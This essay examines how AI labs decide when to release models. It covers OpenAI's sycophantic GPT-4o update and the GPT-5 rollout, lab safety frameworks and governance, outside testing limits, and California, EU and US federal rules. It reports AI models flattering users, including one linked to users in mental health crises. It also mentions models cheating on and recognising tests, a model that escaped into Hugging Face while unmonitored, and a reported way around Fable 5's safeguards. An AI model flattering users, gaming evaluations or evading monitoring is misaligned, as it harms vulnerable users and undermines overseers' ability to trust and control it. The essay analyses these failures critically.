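OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the model passed its checks.

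The problem began in training, where OpenAI grades a model's answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, changed the model's memory and used more recent data. Each change had looked good by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

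An invented example shows how users' votes can cause flattery to be rewarded without anyone deciding to reward it. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' votes, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the votes count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer wins whenever the votes count for more than a third.

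OpenAI then tested the update in three ways that matter here:

- Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares them with everyone else, users seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back each day.
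- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. If they are right, managers had a more specific warning than OpenAI's account suggests.

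OpenAI's managers released the update because its numbers were good, despite a few colleagues' doubts. The company later said this was "the wrong call". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising absurd ideas. It told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

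Restoring the earlier version of GPT‑4o did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described that version as more balanced, but Sam Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included the restored one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose the restored version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company therefore withdrew the embarrassing update within days but left a less obvious form of the same fault in a product with 500 million weekly users.

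The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases can't establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, or which version was responsible, but they are a reason why safety checks might need to cover faults that sound merely annoying.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat faults such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and said it would give expert testers' opinions more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

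More time alone would probably not have prevented the mistake. None of the published accounts describes an earlier launch date or an investor who wanted the update sooner. OpenAI completed the checks it had, but it lacked a test that Anthropic had developed for its own models in 2022. OpenAI was already working on such a test, so a delay would have helped if the company had used the time to finish it. Otherwise, another month of the same A/B test might only have confirmed that users liked the flattering responses.

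Investors may still have influenced the decision by affecting which measure OpenAI relied on. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that OpenAI was under enormous pressure to justify its valuation, which meant continually increasing the number of people who used and paid for ChatGPT. The rate at which users returned had become an important measure by April 2025. A company that needs to show growth has a reason to trust a test that predicts growth. But Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had introduced such measures in early 2023 to improve the product, and any consumer company would want them.

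### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold and wanted GPT-4o back.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI removed its older models from ChatGPT as each account received GPT-5, with no transition period. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Some people had built their work around it, and others thought of it as a friend. Platformer reported that OpenAI had assumed almost everyone would be happy with an upgrade.

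GPT-5 also worked badly at first. ChatGPT's "autoswitcher", which chose the version of the model that answered each question, broke for part of the first day. As a result, Altman wrote, GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) added that AI companies had promised so much that a more ordinary advance was bound to disappoint. Big promises may help a lab with investors, but they also lead users to expect more from the product.

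OpenAI agreed within about a day to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 all paying users could choose it. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman later admitted the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout".

That same week, traffic from developers who build on OpenAI's models doubled within 48 hours, and ChatGPT reached a new high in users every day, Altman said in an interview quoted by Futurism. An investor who saw only these figures would have thought the launch a great success. The figures probably reflect different groups of people, since developers were trying a model that was good at coding while some subscribers missed one they had liked talking to.

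It is hard to tell how many users were unhappy. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first days of the #Keep4o protest. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, but the posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu later collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag. These show that the protest lasted, but they are little evidence of what the hundreds of millions of people who didn't join it thought.

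OpenAI's own figure has the opposite weakness. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but free users had been unable to choose it since the previous August. If one user in 20 was paying, and the 0.1% refers to all users, about 2% of those who had the choice still picked GPT-4o every day, and they had to select it over the default. The announcement gave them about two weeks' notice, although Altman had promised "plenty".

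OpenAI could have avoided most of what went wrong in August without delaying the launch. It could have released GPT-5 on the same day and kept GPT-4o available for a few months, as it ended up doing. That would have taken scarce computing capacity, and Altman said the company was out of chips. A model can pass every test its maker sets and still not be ready for users if the switch from the old one breaks their work. Ordinary tests of the model's answers would not reveal this, because the problem is how the company introduces the model.

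GPT-5 also seems to have been better for vulnerable users than the model that users wanted back. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. It was less validating and pushed back more against delusions, which may be part of why some people found it cold. A lab that judged readiness only by complaints would have rated GPT-5 as less ready than the older model, even though it was safer.

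Some of the users' complaints were reasonable. A writer who had spent a year learning how to work with GPT-4o had lost something useful, whatever the psychiatrists thought of GPT-5. OpenAI said the complaints had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a warmer personality and more ways for users to adjust it. To protect users, from September 2025 ChatGPT could also switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

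### When investors and users want the same thing

Pressure for an early launch can come from users as well as investors. Users often want a new model as soon as possible, and their usage produces the growth figures that impress investors. Developers doubled their traffic in two days because GPT-5 was useful to them, and each week of delay would have deprived them of that use. Anthropic's customers also move to new models quickly.

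Users and investors agree most on quality that users can see, because customers who leave a bad product slow the growth that investors watch. An investor who understood the business would not want a lab to launch an obviously bad model. Altman's "code red" memo served both groups by putting ChatGPT's quality ahead of advertising.

Early user figures can mislead. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that ChatGPT's revenue from mobile apps rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, according to Wu. People who subscribed that day had barely used the model, so the increase reflected their expectations. A lab that soon needs a good figure to show investors can therefore get one from a launch before the model's faults appear.

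Usage data can make a slow harm look like success for a while, because a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot visits more often. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI, telling staff that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that his message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A more likeable chatbot can be a better one, and OpenAI said it had reduced the serious mental health risks first. But a daily-user target counts people who return because they can't cope without ChatGPT the same way as people who return because it helps them.

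Rare failures hardly affect user growth. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which the Times reporters put at about 560,000 people. Many would have been ill anyway. Even if all of them stopped using ChatGPT, the loss would be roughly a seventieth of the growth target in the October memo.

Small trials are also poor at detecting rare failures. Researchers need about 4,900 side-by-side votes for an 80% chance of detecting that users prefer a new model 52% of the time. Suppose the same model raises the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.08%, which is 50,000 more people among 500 million users. For an 80% chance of detecting that increase, researchers would need about 1.2 million people on each version and a reliable way to recognise the signs.

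OpenAI had enough users for a trial of that size in April 2025, but it lacked the measurement because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. A lab can add this measurement before a scandal occurs, but the work costs money and may reveal a reason not to launch.

Long-term investors have some reason to care about these harms. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025, and a large enough verdict would hurt its shareholders. But lawsuits take years, so shareholders who plan to sell soon can ignore most of that risk.

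User data is weakest on harm to people who aren't customers. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the other person in the conflict missed out on an apology but never got to rate the model. Similarly, if a model helps a criminal break into a company's systems, the lab's usage figures may show a satisfied user but won't show the company's loss. If the model refuses, the lab records a complaint.

Users and investors can both want changes that put other people at risk. A lab that loosens its safeguards because customers complain about refusals, as they did with the first Claude Fable, may also increase its revenue. Those customers are sometimes right, because a filter that blocks ordinary security work protects nobody. But to find out which refusals are necessary, a lab has to test what malicious users could do with the model, which user satisfaction doesn't measure.

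## The labs' own rules for deciding when to release

The current versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set rules for testing what malicious users could do with a model and for deciding whether to release it. If the rules restrain releases, a chief executive who wants to launch a model before a funding round has to persuade somebody who doesn't care about the round.

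The rules cover only the worst dangers. OpenAI's framework applies to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that flatters its users or damages their work can pass every check. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion from the framework to other policies, so the test result it reportedly got wrong in the hurried GPT-4o launch would no longer count under the framework.

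### From a test result to a launch

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it would make an existing danger significantly worse, and "Critical" if it would create a new kind of danger. If tests suggest that a new model may have reached High for hacking, for example, the release decision goes through six steps.

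1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders.
2. The group decides whether the model has reached the threshold. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory trial or an attempt by outside experts to misuse the model.
3. If the model has reached High, staff report on how it could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent this, how well they work and what risk remains.
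4. The group recommends launching, testing further or strengthening the safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The deep dive is probably the slowest part, and it is optional. OpenAI said it wanted automated tests that would suit "a faster cadence of model deployment". It dated this version April 15, 2025, the day before it launched o3. Some testers reportedly had less than a week with o3 before the launch.

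OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in a weak position to resist a hurried launch. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. The group also has to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The board has more power, but the framework doesn't require the company to wait for its review. That could matter a great deal for an open-weight model, because OpenAI can't withdraw one after releasing it.

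Anthropic publishes its main review, called a Risk Report, every three to six months rather than with each launch. The report covers the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The board receives it afterwards. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

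Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. Staff look more closely if the model reaches an "alert threshold", which they set below the dangerous level to leave a margin. If the model reaches the dangerous level, they write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The "appropriate governance function" must then agree before the launch.

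Google doesn't say who performs this function, although the February 2025 version of its framework named several internal councils. A review of the new text, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed some of the changes but called the governance section "thin" and criticised the reliance on internal judgment.

None of the three labs sets a minimum number of days for testing. A lab could release a model after a week of automated tests without breaking its rules, provided that the people who approve the launch find the results convincing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

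### Pauses, exceptions and rivals

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must happen before a dangerous model launches? | Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk | Two executives must find the risk assessment adequate and the risks justified | An internal body must accept the remaining risk |
| Must development ever pause? | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards | Yes, but only for the most capable models and in two situations that depend on rivals | The text has no general pause, but further development requires adequate security |
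| Can a rival's model justify weaker safeguards? | Yes, on three conditions | Yes, but the board and an outside trust must approve if this argument plays a major role | Yes, as one factor among several |
| Who can accept a remaining risk? | The chief executive | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The unnamed internal body |
| Who can change the rules? | The chief executive, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The board, after consulting the trust | Unnamed corporate bodies review changes |

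OpenAI has the strictest wording on pauses. If a model reaches the Critical capability level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it can end the halt as soon as it has done so. With Astra, it announced stricter security rules and paused only the work that didn't meet them.

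OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model came that far, but it announced a rewrite on August 18, 2026, eleven days after warning that Astra might be Critical. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company said the old text no longer fitted the systems it was building. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was still working on a framework for this.

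The clauses on rivals matter more for launch dates. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google can take rivals' models into account when it judges how much risk its own would add, and its rules don't require it to announce this or to keep stronger safeguards than the rival.

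These clauses rest on a sensible argument that a lab protects few people by holding back its model if criminals can already download an equally capable one. But small additions to risk can build up. If each new release raises the total risk by 5%, and each lab decides that 5% isn't meaningful, the risk will be 63% higher after ten releases, even though no single decision looked reckless.

In the economic models, a lab that waits loses revenue when a rival launches. Under these clauses, the rival's launch can also reduce the safety work the lab has to finish before its own launch, just when the lab most wants to launch.

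None of the frameworks lists a funding round or a share price as a reason to relax a safeguard. Anthropic's framework comes closest to allowing a financial argument. When the company justifies a risk partly by pointing to rivals, it must also discuss the benefits of going ahead, including its ability to contribute to safety research. That ability depends on revenue, so an executive could sincerely argue that a profitable launch is good for safety.

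### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. This applied regardless of what other labs did. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with a third version, which it said would reinforce what had worked and improve the rest.

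The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if a model can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that its developer show that even the most powerful governments couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for such a model includes ambitious security research, detailed records of AI development, tests of the model's behaviour and a Risk Report that outsiders review. These steps are useful, but Anthropic could complete them all without meeting the standard it recommends.

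Anthropic's main reason was that one careful lab can't control the total risk. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It also said that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and launches in two situations, but only for a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that would come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

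- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a lab is most tempted to hurry. Fudenberg and Koh's games suggest that conditional restraint can work if each firm quickly learns what the other is doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

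Critics objected that the old policy read as an unconditional promise. If Anthropic had always meant to hold back only when others did, it could have written that. A promise to pause is also most valuable when it is hard to keep, so removing it because rivals might not pause defeats much of its purpose.

In reply to readers, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, but any company has that freedom, and the clarification doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything. A better defence of the rewrite is that a promise the company would break under pressure was of little use, while the new Risk Reports at least let outsiders see its reasoning. Even so, the rewrite removed the rule most likely to force an inconvenient delay.

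The rewritten policy took effect on the day Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, and just over three months before the company filed its draft prospectus. No public evidence connects the rewrite to either event. Anthropic then withheld Mythos Preview from the public even though the new policy didn't require this, so it seems unlikely that the company loosened its rules to launch that model.

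Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to the policy shows how easily a lab can adjust its own checks. On May 14, 2025, the company narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that the few employees capable of such a theft didn't significantly affect the risk.

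An earlier entry in the log shows that strict deadlines can make testing worse. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and said the extra days had made the tests better. It extended the limit to six months, partly to avoid rushed work.

Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some changes tightened it, such as one in April that gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Others loosened it. A July change, for example, lets the company show the complete reports to as few as 200 employees instead of all regular staff. Anthropic has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, but that could be the day of a launch.

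### Who can overrule a chief executive

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to stop a launch. In October 2025 OpenAI completed the legal restructuring that SoftBank's investment depended on. Because OpenAI had begun as a charity, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. Under the terms it agreed with them, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company and can appoint and remove its directors.

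The committee belongs to the Foundation's board. It can demand more safeguards or halt a release, even one that OpenAI's other rules would allow. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. On paper, this is the strongest protection against investor pressure at any of the three labs.

The people involved are less independent than the structure suggests. When the agreement took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was not on the company's board but could attend its meetings. The attorneys general don't approve individual launches. They could go to court if OpenAI broke the terms, but a case would probably take much longer than a launch.

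Anthropic has a different arrangement, described in its prospectus. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Those directors could order the chief executive to postpone a launch. But if the directors refused, the trustees would have to replace them and wait for the new board to act, which would be difficult in the week before a release.

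The trustees have a direct say in one case, when Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose. Both the board and the trust must then approve the Risk Report. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument relies on those risks heavily enough to require both approvals.

Anthropic's seven founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. They can use it to choose the directors whom the trust doesn't appoint, but it gives them no separate power over launches. Its main effect on timing is to stop outside shareholders from voting in directors who would push for faster or slower releases.

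Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He described the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and expected it to gain control once enough founders leave. If he is right, the trustees might lose a dispute over a launch that the founders and employees both wanted. Many of those founders and employees own shares, so they would also gain from a higher share price.

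As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must have its directors balance shareholders' interests with those of the people its conduct materially affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could cite this duty to defend a fast launch as easily as a delay. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and at a listed company they need shares worth at least $2 million or 2% of the total, whichever is less.

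| Who | Can they stop a single launch? | Can they replace directors? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No, it only advises | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | No, but the Foundation's board can |
| State attorneys general | Only through a court, if OpenAI breaks its terms | Not under those terms |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Apparently, by refusing approval | No |
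| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals | Yes, a majority |
| Anthropic's founders, through their special share | No | Yes, those the trust doesn't choose |
| Shareholders who sue over the public benefit duty | Only if a court orders it | No |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could be its quickest check on a release, since the job includes approving launch decisions. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Google DeepMind has published nothing comparable about who could overrule its executives. Its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary company with no public benefit duty.

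### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that the card was still missing on April 9. Google had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports for all major new models, and had made similar promises to the G7 governments and at a summit in Seoul.

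A spokesperson replied that Google had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming". The company didn't answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. A Google product leader told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the company would publish a model card when the model became generally available. But Google had already opened the experimental version to all Gemini app users. It published a short model card in mid-April.

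The missing card shows that Google was willing to launch before outsiders could check its work. Google may still have run all its tests in full, because a lab can finish testing and be slow to write up the results. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, blamed the growing pressure companies face to be first and best, but she was describing the industry in general. Nobody with inside knowledge has explained Google's choice.

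Earlier that year, OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the system card, Nolan and Kahn noted. A lab can easily postpone a promised document by calling a release experimental, without changing any of its rules. Google's current framework also allows it to skip the full capability assessment for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. That exception is reasonable if the group really is small.

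### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that he thinks AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule.

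Robinson also criticised OpenAI's "iterative deployment", in which the company releases models, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quoted his argument that the method "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

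Few people have seen as many OpenAI launches from the inside as Robinson, and he made the criticism under his own name, so he is a better witness on the company's general pace than an anonymous employee who worked on one model. But his complaint is about how the company works, and it doesn't establish that any particular launch date changed or that investors caused the hurry.

His criticism fits what happened in July, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Constantin, citing OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported that the new monitoring system wasn't running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. Rules based on thresholds share this weakness. If staff underestimate a model's capabilities, they can follow the procedure correctly and still leave out a safeguard they need.

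The procedure also needs enough people to carry it out. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in the same month. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Under the framework, the chief executive is responsible for providing enough resources for safety work, so a company in a hurry could weaken its checks without changing the rules.

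### Has an internal body ever stopped a launch?

There is no well-documented case of a committee, board or trust at one of these labs stopping a launch that the chief executive wanted. The Astra pause followed from OpenAI's framework, but the company's leaders announced it themselves, and nobody has reported that they resisted it. Anthropic's leaders likewise chose to withhold Mythos Preview. Mira Murati made sure OpenAI's old safety board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, but the company still released the model.

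Such cases could exist without the public knowing. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that his committee could ask OpenAI to delay a model's release until the company had added safeguards. He declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. A committee could also influence launch dates without using its powers, if executives postpone a model because they expect the committee to object.

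The clearest example of a lab holding back a product because of its own standards comes from Google, before ChatGPT existed. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google executives had repeatedly refused engineers' requests to release a chatbot called Meena, saying at least once that it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google later renamed the system LaMDA and used a version of it to run Bard, despite objections from some staff. The technology had improved by then, but Google also had a rival with a very popular chatbot.

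## Outside testers, auditors and governments as checks on release dates

A committee that answers to the chief executive would find it hard to postpone a launch the chief executive wants. Outsiders are more independent, but most need the lab's permission to see an unreleased model, and few have the power to delay its release.

### What testers can finish in a few days

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days with a new model instead of weeks, as had happened with OpenAI's o3 the year before. Several groups often share one connection to the model, and the lab limits how much they can use it.

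A lab's cap on simultaneous test runs can matter as much as the number of days it gives the tester. In a hypothetical example, a tester wants to run a model on 200 long tasks, five times each, and each run takes six hours. The 1,000 runs would take 10 days if the tester can do 25 at once, and 50 days if the lab allows only five. With one week and a cap of five, the tester would finish 140 runs and have no time left to study the results.

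If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 140 attempts has a 13% chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance.

Good tests are also getting more expensive. Leading models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the results barely distinguish them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked for a harder version, in which models must exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. To build it, he would have to buy those flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, a small expense for a frontier lab but a large one for most testers.

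More time and money would not solve every problem outside testers face. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that models cheat more than they used to and are learning to recognise tests. Testers then have to guess how a model would behave if it did not detect that it was being tested.

Chan traced most of these problems to labs giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. A tester can refuse to endorse a model or complain publicly about the schedule, as METR did with o3, but may then get less access next time. Such complaints also usually come out on or after launch day, too late to affect the date.

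Labs can arrange much more testing when they want to. Anthropic said the American and British governments, private groups and its own staff spent a combined thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch. That figure doesn't show how long any one outside tester had.

### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

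- publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days
- publish a report on each new frontier model before or at the same time as its release, including a summary of the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators
- tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger
- send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

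SB 53 sets no minimum testing time and doesn't require anyone to approve a launch. A lab can comply by publishing a report on launch day, even if the report shows that no outsider tested the model. Even so, the law would probably have forced Google to finish the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro sooner or launch the model later, because Google released the model weeks before the card. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that exemption could hardly have covered every user of the Gemini app.

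The duty to follow the framework could also delay a launch. If a lab has promised to finish a certain check before release, skipping that check breaks the law. But the lab writes its own promises, and the legal duty to keep them gives it a good reason to make them vaguer. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have directly barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

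The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Since August 2, 2025, companies launching general-purpose models in Europe have had to document them. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies that make models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. For models already on sale before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

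Companies don't need the European Commission's permission to release a model. Since August 2, 2026, however, the Commission has been able to demand that they restrict, withdraw or recall one, and to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion in July, a 3% fine would be nearly $2 billion, which is large enough to matter to shareholders.

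Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The code suggests that 20 working days is enough time for most evaluations, which is far more than some testers now get. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by launch day, but the office can accept a short interim version and wait up to 15 working days for the full one.

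A lab can also keep a European delay from holding up its first release by launching elsewhere. In June 2023 Google postponed Bard's EU launch after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received enough information. EU users got the chatbot in July, nearly four months after users in the United States and Britain, and by then Google had already shown investors its answer to ChatGPT.

### The executive order of June 2026

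President Donald Trump set up a federal review in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), signed on June 2, 2026. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together.

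Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. Some summaries, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, instead describe the 30 days as coming before public release. The review need not delay the launch if the lab plans ahead, because 30 days is a maximum and the lab could hand over the model while still running its own tests.

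Industry pressure helped keep the review period short. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reported that a draft from May allowed the government 90 days, and that some companies wanted 14. Ninety days is almost twice the gap between Anthropic's launches of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. According to Lawfare, the White House called off a signing ceremony in May about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly warned him that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

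| Rule | Status | Can it hold a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only if the report isn't ready or the lab's own framework requires a delay |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Launches need no approval, but the Commission can demand a withdrawal |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Yes, if the lab itself finds the risk unacceptable |
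| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary, signed in June 2026 | Not on paper |

The order's tests also cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that encouraged users' delusions, would not become a covered model for that reason.

### Two models withdrawn on June 12

Ten days after Trump signed the order, a separate government action took two models off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, it received an export control directive to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to ensure compliance.

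The trouble began when researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

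Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and also a competitor, made the finding that led to the product being taken off sale. The published details don't show whether Amazon wanted this outcome.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide by the next day, 19 days after the directive. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to The Free Press Journal.

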